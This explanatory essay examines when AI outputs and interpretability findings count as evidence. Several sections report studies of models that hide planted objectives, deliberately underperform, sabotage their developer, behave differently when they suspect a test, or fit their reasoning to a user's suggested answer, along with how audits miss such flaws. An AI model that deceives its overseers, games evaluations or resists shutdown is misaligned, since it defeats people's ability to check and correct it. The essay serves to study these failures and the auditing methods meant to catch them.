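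Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold on nuts and grain, which causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. Researchers can't ethically feed it to people, but they can study how the human liver processes it, which is the stage where rats and mice differ. Human livers process it as rat livers do, so the results from rats are a better guide to the effect on people.

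The doctor could use the same strategy. Even without a full account of her system, she can ask what is likely to be different about scans from another hospital, such as the machine that took them. Researchers could run similar scans from both machines through the system and check whether the "ragged edge" feature responds the same way. If it does, and if the verdict depends on nothing else that varies with the machine, the change of machine shouldn't affect the system's accuracy. The second condition would be hard to establish. But the comparison requires no biopsies, so researchers could make it before the system had any track record at the other hospital.

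It would not detect a difference in the patients. If tuberculosis is common in the area the other hospital serves, more of its patients will have ragged scars on their lungs. The system could process their scans exactly as before and still be wrong more often, because a ragged outline would be weaker evidence of cancer there.

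## Answers traced to the wrong source

Suppose researchers inspect the doctor's system and find that it based its diagnosis of cancer on traces the scanner left in the image, and not on the spot itself. The patient may still have cancer, but the diagnosis no longer gives the doctor a reason to think so, because the system would have given the same diagnosis for a scar imaged on the same machine.

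Philosophers distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a belief is false, such as a biopsy that finds only scar tissue. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the reason for holding a belief doesn't support it. In John Pollock's example, an object looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance no longer shows that it is. The scanner traces undercut the verdict in the same way.

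### "You only believe that because ..."

People often try to undercut a belief by saying where it came from. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned one of his own beliefs this way. He had studied at Oxford, where most students came to accept a distinction between statements that are true by their meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is, while students at Harvard mostly came to reject it. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him because he couldn't claim to have better reasons than the Harvard students.

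An argument of this kind is a debunking argument. Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its general form, which is roughly this:

1. Some cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause does not track the truth about the matter.
3. So the person is not justified in holding the belief.

The usual reply is correct that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and that the person may have other reasons for it. But this doesn't help a doctor whose only reason is the system's verdict. A better reply is that the premises are often hard to establish. Nobody can send Cohen to Harvard and see what he ends up believing. But with an AI model, researchers can test the first premise with interventions.

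The researchers also need to check whether the bad cause was necessary. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin", and only one went through "Texas". The doctor's system might also respond to both the scanner and the outline, and either might have been enough for it to report cancer. If the researchers remove the scanner feature and the cancer score stays high because of the outline, the doctor keeps most of her reason to believe the verdict.

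### Wrong answers to questions the model could answer

In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model got only 62 right, or 48.1 percent.

The model gave 62 right answers and 67 wrong ones, and guessing would give about 50 percent right. All of its answers, including the right ones, had become worthless as evidence because they no longer helped a reader tell which option was correct.

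The score alone doesn't show whether the hint of harm changed which option the model treated as true, or whether the model selected the right option and switched at the last step. To find out, the researchers used a feature that is normally active on correct answers. In 93 percent of cases, it was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one, so the model usually still distinguished between them.

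Normally, certain attention heads find the option marked as correct and carry its letter to the output. After a hint of harm, these heads often attended to the wrong option, which rules out a switch at the last step. The main cause seemed to be a feature that is usually active when the model detects a harmful request and offers something else instead. Together with features for harmful content, it lowered the heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing this refusal feature alone returned accuracy to 93 percent.

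The wrong answers may not have been the model's judgments. The definition on which a system judges something true whenever it gives it as its answer now looks too crude. If an armed man asked you which way your friend went and you pointed the wrong way, that wouldn't be evidence that you have a poor sense of direction. Similarly, the 67 wrong answers are not evidence that the model was ignorant about the subjects of the questions.

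The comparison with a liar is limited, however. A liar who knows which of two options is right will always choose the other, so a listener who realizes this can believe the opposite of what the liar says. The model instead scored close to chance, and the mechanism looks more like two processes interfering with each other than a plan to mislead. It seems best to say that the model had a judgment, in the limited sense that it marked one option as correct, but often failed to report it in its answer.

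A track record that combines answers given with and without the hint would be misleading. The model got 74 percent of all 258 answers right, but it was always right without the hint and no better than a coin toss with it. When the hint was present, an investigator could have found the right answer much more often by reading the "correct answer" feature than by reading the model's answer.

The results are preliminary, and Anthropic asked readers to treat them like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The explanation is also incomplete. Making the incorrect option look more harmful to the model restored accuracy to 81 percent, but making the correct option look less harmful did not consistently help. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 100 percent even with the hints. Goel and colleagues don't know whether that training created the mechanism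 or only extended it to new situations.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

People often ask for a second opinion after giving their own. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. In its written reasoning it gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

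The attribution graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's answer. The model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it would later multiply by. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, which the model could compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

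The true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is close. But the user wanted a check and didn't get one. In Goldman's terms, the model was a non-discriminating reflector, so its agreement should not change the user's confidence.

A user could have found this out without access to the model's internals by asking again with a different suggestion. The graph added an account of how the number arose in one reply. Lindsey and colleagues point out that they already had a clear guess about what they would find, which investigators of a new problem usually don't. The graph also couldn't show why the model used the hint.

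### Faults that began in the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read these conversations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had concluded that the user's first language was really Russian. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but this does not seem to have caused the switch. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations where the model switched to five different languages, the descriptions mentioned each language well before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

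The idea often appeared before any plausible clue, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They thought someone might have translated prompts into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

This is close to a standard debunking argument, because a clerical error led the model to identify the user as a Russian speaker. The finding is also more convincing than most from an NLA, because anyone with access to the training data can check that the faulty examples exist. A more direct test would be to remove those examples, retrain the model and see whether it stops switching languages.

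On one math problem, Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 even though its written calculations consistently gave 24. The same researchers already suspected that the model had memorized math problems with wrong answers attached, and an NLA helped them trace the behavior to its training data. A user who saw both numbers would have good reason to prefer 24, because only that number was calculated from the problem.

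### Track records from tests the model recognizes

A language model's track record comes largely from tests, and recent models can often tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests are weaker evidence of how it will behave the rest of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that this could mean test results no longer predict behavior in use.

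If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results understate how often it will misbehave in real use, and the gap grows with the share of tests it suspects. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tests, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected 260 of them, all 10 failures came from the other 740, so its expected failure rate in real use, where it suspects nothing, is about 1.4 percent rather than 1 percent. If it suspected 950, the expected rate is 10 in 50, or 20 percent.

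Testers usually count how often a model writes that it might be in a test. This count can fall even when models recognize more tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the institute asked two Claude models after each conversation whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

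Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked in Opus 4.6's activations for unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation and had an NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, and a conversation counted as "aware" if at least one of the 50 did. Two of the researchers also judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97 percent.

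Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure went up and down when it should.

- They compared 16 sets of tests with real use. The measure was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. According to Anthropic, it was 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent on ordinary conversations with users. It also flagged 2 of 50 real programming sessions at Anthropic, but both turned out to be about designing tests.
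- They steered the model toward or away from awareness of being tested. On all six sets of tests they tried, the measure rose when they steered toward it and fell when they steered away.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 sets of tests to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

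The comparison with real use is essential because a conversation is flagged if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions tests. An NLA that mentioned tests at random in only 0.1 percent of its descriptions would flag about 5 percent of conversations. The low figure for ordinary conversations makes random mentions an unlikely explanation of the results. A tendency to mention tests whenever a text looks like an exam is harder to rule out. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

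The percentages mean little on their own. One test checked whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In that test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected it was being tested, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

Other methods of detecting unspoken awareness have not worked well. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognized a test, and to keep any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers; the Jacobian lens; and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They scored each method by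 how often it ranked a random case with the symbol above a random case without it, where chance is 50 percent. The best median scores were 66 percent for the probes, 72 percent for the lens and 63 percent for the oracles. The study did not cover NLAs, and its model reacted mostly to exam-like formats, not to signs of what a tester was looking for.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that probes could distinguish tests from real conversations in all six open models they studied. But a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The models may usually have recognized tests without saying so, or the probes may only have picked up the difference between exam questions and casual chat.

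It is also unclear how much suspicion changes what models do. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which steering a model's awareness of being tested changed safety-relevant behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. They also cite a study in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* adds that if real tasks look just like the test tasks, a model that grows suspicious because of the task will probably also do so in real use, so the test results are still a fair guide. Unspoken awareness therefore seems to be a reason to give a good test record less weight, but not to disregard it.

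### Searching for a planted flaw

In most of these cases, researchers either knew that something had gone wrong or had caused it deliberately. To test how well investigators do without that knowledge, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that put chocolate in every recipe. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human investigators discovered the hidden objective.

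AI investigators do worse. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent solved the same puzzle in 13 percent of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Attempts by agents of the same kind are not independent, because the agents tend to miss the same things. If they were independent, ten attempts would include at least one success about 75 percent of the time. A success is also useful only if someone recognizes it among the failures. Anthropic found that individual agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses.

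In 2026, the agents with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, partly because the researchers had trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. Investigators of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the agents could search the documents used to plant the flaw, they often found it almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

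Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time by only chatting with the model, and 58.0 percent of the time with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. One tool steered models toward honesty, which often made them admit to faults they didn't have and misled the agent.

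All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the experiment can't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included normal models in a search for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Investigators with access to the internals missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones, though mainly because they relied on reading the models' answers.

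### When finding nothing is evidence

One bad source can be enough reason to stop trusting an answer, but a search that finds none is not enough to justify trusting it, because the search covers only some of the ways the answer could be wrong. Even if nothing improper influenced the answer, the system might have relied on a relevant but weak sign, such as a ragged outline in a patient who once had tuberculosis.

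This asymmetry is not a law of logic, however. It depends on how often a search finds a flaw that is there (the detection rate) and how often it reports one that isn't (the false alarm rate). If p is the probability of a flaw before the search, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the probability of a flaw after a search that finds nothing is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a certain flaw. The first two detection rates below are similar to those of the NLA agents and the best tool in *AuditBench*. The other numbers are invented.

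| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Probability of a flaw if the search reports one | Probability of a flaw if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 79% | 18% |
| 58% | 1% | 94% | 10% |
| 95% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |

In the first row, a reported flaw is strong evidence and a clean result is almost worthless. In the last row, a reported flaw leaves the question open, while a clean result nearly settles it. A reported flaw is stronger evidence than a clean result when a search misses a lot and rarely raises false alarms. Searches inside language models clearly miss a lot, but nobody has measured their false alarm rates well enough to say how much weight a reported flaw deserves.

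A detection rate also applies only to a particular kind of flaw. An X-ray that shows no fracture is excellent evidence against a broken thighbone but much weaker evidence against a hairline crack in a small wrist bone. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a human investigator, working with an AI agent that tested the models' behavior, correctly identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, a clean result from the full audit is some evidence that a model isn't openly sabotaging its developer, but much weaker evidence that it isn't doing so secretly.

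The doctor's question is narrower, so a useful search is more feasible. Researchers could train several copies of her system, plant the scanner shortcut in half of them, and ask investigators to identify those copies without knowing which they are. If the investigators find 19 of every 20 planted shortcuts, rarely flag a sound copy, and then find no shortcut in the system she uses, she has good evidence that it doesn't depend on the scanner. They might detect fewer of the shortcuts that arise in ordinary training, since planted ones may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this worry about their own planted behaviors, because brief, narrow training may change only a small and easily interpreted part of a model.

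## Explanations that convince but are false

Suppose the doctor's system relies on scanner traces, but the researchers who inspected it tell her that it based its verdict on the outline of the spot. They ran their supporting experiment correctly, but it would have given the same result whichever of the two the system used. Their explanation is an interpretability illusion, meaning that it looks convincing and passes some test but is false. In the earlier calculation with two rules, this is an inspection that is equally likely to report "sound" for either rule, so it should not change the doctor's confidence. It will probably raise her confidence anyway, because she thinks someone has checked.

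The earlier explanation of the networks that rearrange five objects was an illusion of this kind, since interventions seemed to support it even in a network where it could not be true. Illusions have several causes, and a check that detects one illusion can easily miss another.

### Labels that fit only one collection of text

An early example involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons in the model's last layer. For each neuron, they found the ten sentences in a large collection that activated it most and asked what those sentences had in common.

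Neuron 221 looked like a neuron for song titles because, among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. But among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, those that activated it most described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, it was most active when a character took out an object, such as a business card from a pocket.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' top tens and 14 percent of the random selections. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Randomly chosen directions looked as meaningful as neurons, with a pattern in 82 percent of their top tens.

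Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two facts about BERT. It gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, and each collection of text occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences farthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar in meaning, but which sentences they are depends on the collection. A direction can thus seem to represent different concepts in different collections, just as someone might decide that "north" means skiing after listing the northernmost towns in Italy, or fishing after listing those in Scotland.

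Researchers can also accept a wrong label because of how they score it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. A common way to score a label is to count how many of the pictures that activate the neuron fit the label. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", because this method ignores the animals that don't activate the neuron. Looking only at the pictures that fit the label gives "dog" a perfect score too, because it ignores the cat. A better score divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. This gives 3/3 for "pet", 3/6 for "animal" and 2/3 for "dog".

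Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores by checking whether each one dropped when a correct set of labels became too narrow and when it became too broad. Only five passed both tests. The researchers regard passing as a minimum requirement, so a high score on even one of those five doesn't guarantee that a label is right.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. The scanner had measured so many places that some were bound to match by chance, and the analysis did not correct for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible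 explanations even for networks with random weights.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some methods produced much the same maps as before, apparently because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. If the doctor saw the spot neatly outlined on such a map, she would learn that it has edges, but not whether the network relied on it.

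Sparse autoencoders have a subtler form of the problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a label based on examples, then used it to judge which words in new examples activated the feature. In the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained model.

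The scores had some meaning, since they fell to near chance in a control where the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. A random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "serendipitous" in it. The label "the word serendipitous" will be correct, but it would be false to conclude that the network had learned something about that word.

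Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while in the random copies they still responded to only one or a few. So sparse autoencoders may well find learned concepts in trained models, but a high average score for the labels is not evidence that they do.

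### Interventions that open an unused path

Researchers rely on interventions to separate information a model uses from information it merely contains. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful intervention can work through a path the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number from its input to its output. If the input is 3, the network turns it into the activation (3, 0, 3). It then computes the output by multiplying the first number by 0, the second by 2 and the third by 1, and adding the results:

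0 × 3 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3

The first number varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. If researchers replace it with its value from a run where the input was 7, the output becomes 7, and they correctly conclude that this number carries the input to the output.

Now suppose that they patch a direction made of equal parts of the first and second numbers. The amount of this direction in the activation depends on the sum of those two numbers, which is 3 in one run and 7 in the other. To raise the sum from 3 to 7 along this direction, they add 2 to each number, which gives the activation (5, 2, 3). The output is:

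0 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7

The patch has exactly the effect that the researchers would predict if this direction carried the input to the output, but the direction doesn't do that in normal use. The patch takes information from the first number and puts it into the second, which is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands some milk to someone, the model answers "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out how the model uses the order of the names and found that one layer component contributed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used an automatic search to find a direction in that component that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching it from a sentence with the names swapped reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent on average, although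 it seldom changed the answer.

Two further tests showed that this result was an illusion. When the researchers replaced the component's whole activation, the preference for the right name rose by 8 percent. When they patched the direction without the part that can't affect the output, the reduction in that preference shrank from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. The same search also found a direction at a point in the model that the information about name order does pass through. Patching that direction made the model prefer the wrong name on average, and removing the part that can't affect the output made little difference. The method can therefore find real causes, but a successful patch alone doesn't show that it has.

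A network like the doctor's could have such a direction for "ragged edge". Strengthening it might raise the cancer score even if the network had never based a verdict on a spot's outline.

### Many explanations that fit equally well

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a network has one correct explanation, which a strict enough test will find. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two layers of three neurons between input and output, and was trained to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

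The researchers first looked for circuits that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or". The circuits had an average of about 536 readings each that were consistent with their activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and using interventions to look for them in the network. Both were present, in the sense that changing the matching activations always had the predicted effect. There were 159 ways to match the procedures to activations.

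When the researchers widened the networks' layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

These numbers probably overstate the practical problem. Two explanations count as different if they place the same step in different neurons, and users seldom care which neurons perform it. The networks are also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that models trained on large and varied data may be different, though they think someone would have to show this. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had at least 3,209 circuits that fit in its last few layers.

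*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two ways that multiple explanations can arise. There may be too little evidence to choose between them, or the network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin" suggest that the second possibility also occurs outside toy networks. When a network does contain several such mechanisms, it would be false to claim that one of them is the only one.

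Whether this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues report that when Makelov and colleagues published their criticism, the developers of the search method replied that its explanations still let people predict and change a model's behavior. That is a good reply for someone who wants to steer a model. But the doctor wants to know whether the verdict depended on the outline, and showing that someone could make it depend on the outline doesn't answer that.

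However, if every explanation that survives testing implies that the system will handle scans from another hospital correctly, she can rely on that prediction without knowing which explanation is true. She has a problem if some of those explanations imply that it won't.

### Natural language autoencoders trained on false descriptions

Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) are especially easy to believe because they are written in ordinary sentences. Their accuracy is easy to measure in part, since many of the sentences are about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, and another model picked out the claims it could check against the text. About 64 percent of claims about general themes were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people, places or other entities, and 24 percent of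 claims about details such as quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Most of the false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, which is a reason to read NLAs for recurring themes. The share of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even though the NLA got better at rebuilding activations.

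An NLA also begins by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. In 2026, researchers tested how much those guesses matter. They used Anthropic's published code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They varied only what Claude wrote for the first stage of training, and kept the second stage, which rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, the same.

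In the first experiment, the researchers added the same sentence to each of Claude's guesses: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the first stage, the NLA reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. The second stage ran for 780 steps and removed the sentence completely within the first 100.

They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its guesses to make it harder to remove. One guess compared a sentence building up a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9 percent of the NLA's descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6 percent did.

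Both results are reassuring. They probably arise because descriptions have a limited length, and a remark that appears for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor recover a particular one. Training therefore favors replacing it with something more informative.

The third experiment was much less reassuring. The researchers asked Claude for false statements related to the text. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one NLA on these false descriptions and another on normal guesses, then compared them on 1,000 new texts. Claude split each description into claims and scored how far each was true of the text. The researchers called a true claim "plausible".

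| | NLA trained on normal guesses | NLA trained on false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained (FVE) after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, but 99.3 percent of what the second one wrote was implausible. Someone who knew only the FVEs would have had almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

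The normal NLA did badly too. During the second stage, its FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70 while the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent. For this model, optimizing FVE made the descriptions less accurate. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but made far more true claims. Different judges rated the two NLAs' claims, on different texts, and FVEs aren't strictly comparable across models, but the contrast is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

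The researchers suggest two explanations for how false descriptions can help to rebuild an activation. One is that a few true words provide most of the information used in the reconstruction. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. NLA descriptions for this model usually have three paragraphs, the last of which is about the final token. Earlier work found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. The researchers also trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of each guess, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

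The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. A clock that is always five hours slow never shows the right time, but anyone who knows the error can work out the time. The reconstructor trains on the same false descriptions, so it could learn what "Portuguese fishing villages" usually indicates about an activation. A person reading the description hasn't had that training and will take it literally.

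Šekrst and Geld had argued that a description could identify an activation without explaining it, and the Qwen experiment is an extreme case. The experiment also shows a limit of the earlier tests for a private code, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French. If false statements carry information through their ordinary meaning, a faithful translation will preserve that information, and the NLA will pass the test.

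The experiment has several limitations. It used one small and fairly old model, and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Nobody would deliberately train an NLA meant for real use on falsehoods. "Plausible" also means true of the text, and a claim can be false of the text but still describe what the model represents. When Claude Opus 4.6 switched to Russian, the NLA described the user as a native Russian speaker, which may have been false but seems to be what the model represented. But misreadings like this by the model probably don't explain most of the false claims about ordinary passages.

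The most worrying implication is that training could preserve mistakes that nobody introduced on purpose. The second stage removed remarks about Carthage because they didn't vary with the activation in a useful way, but a mistake that does vary with the text could survive. Suppose Claude tended to guess that a model suspects a test whenever a text looked like an exam. That guess would help the reconstructor by indicating an exam-like text, so training would be unlikely to remove it even if the model suspected nothing. No one has shown that this happened in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, but a high FVE would not rule it out. The comparisons that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made between tests and realistic versions of the same tests are therefore stronger evidence than a high FVE.

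An NLA that is often wrong can still be a good source of ideas if someone checks them by other means, as researchers did for the switch to Russian and the answer 491.

### Checks that expose illusions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against alternatives. Studies of particular illusions make overlapping recommendations. Each recommended check is good at exposing only some illusions.

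| Illusion | A check that would expose it | What researchers would see |
|---|---|---|
| A label that fits one collection of text | Predict what will activate the neuron in a different collection | The predictions fail |
| A map or feature that owes nothing to training | Apply the same method to a network with random weights | The results look about as good |
| An intervention that opens an unused path | Replace the whole component, or patch only the part of the direction that can affect the output | The effect shrinks or disappears |
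| One of many explanations that fit | Look for rivals that pass the same test | The rivals pass too |
| A false description from an NLA | Compare it with the text, the training data or another method | Nothing else supports it |

Comparing a trained network with random ones often takes little computation, because it doesn't require training another model. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to perhaps 20 versions with randomized weights. If the trained network were no different from the others, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance of getting the best result, or a little under 5 percent. Researchers can also randomize only some layers to test narrower questions, such as whether a pattern was already present in the numbers that represent the words. But beating a random network is a weak test. It wouldn't help to choose between the 85 circuits in the "exclusive or" network,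 because they all came from a trained network that did its task perfectly.

Predicting new data is a harder test to pass by luck, provided that researchers state the prediction in advance. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when they start from different random numbers, so a prediction should also hold for a second autoencoder. A false explanation can still pass if it predicts all the new cases correctly, so the data have to include cases where it would go wrong, as scans from another hospital do for the scanner shortcut.

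To find such cases, researchers need to consider what else would have produced the same result. They can then choose an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different outcomes. If several explanations still fit the results, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. It adds that asking fewer questions of the network won't narrow them to one, because an easier test cannot rule out more explanations than a harder one.

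Independent methods are the best protection against errors built into one method. But if two tools both learned from Claude's guesses about what models think, they could make the same mistake, and their agreement would add little. The methods also have to agree on the same claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders generally supported the NLA's descriptions, but noted that the features usually stand for broader concepts than the descriptions mention. For example, a "Korean history" feature supports the claim that a passage is about Korean history, but provides almost no support for the name of a particular king.

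Exploration can still be useful under these proposals, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that aims only to generate hypotheses. The proposals matter when someone wants to rely on the result. The doctor can't run the checks herself, but she doesn't need to understand sparse autoencoders to ask whether the researchers tried their method on a random network or made any predictions before they looked.

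### Feeling that one understands

Illusions are more dangerous because people are bad at judging how well they understand a mechanism. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for facts, film plots, or procedures such as baking cookies.

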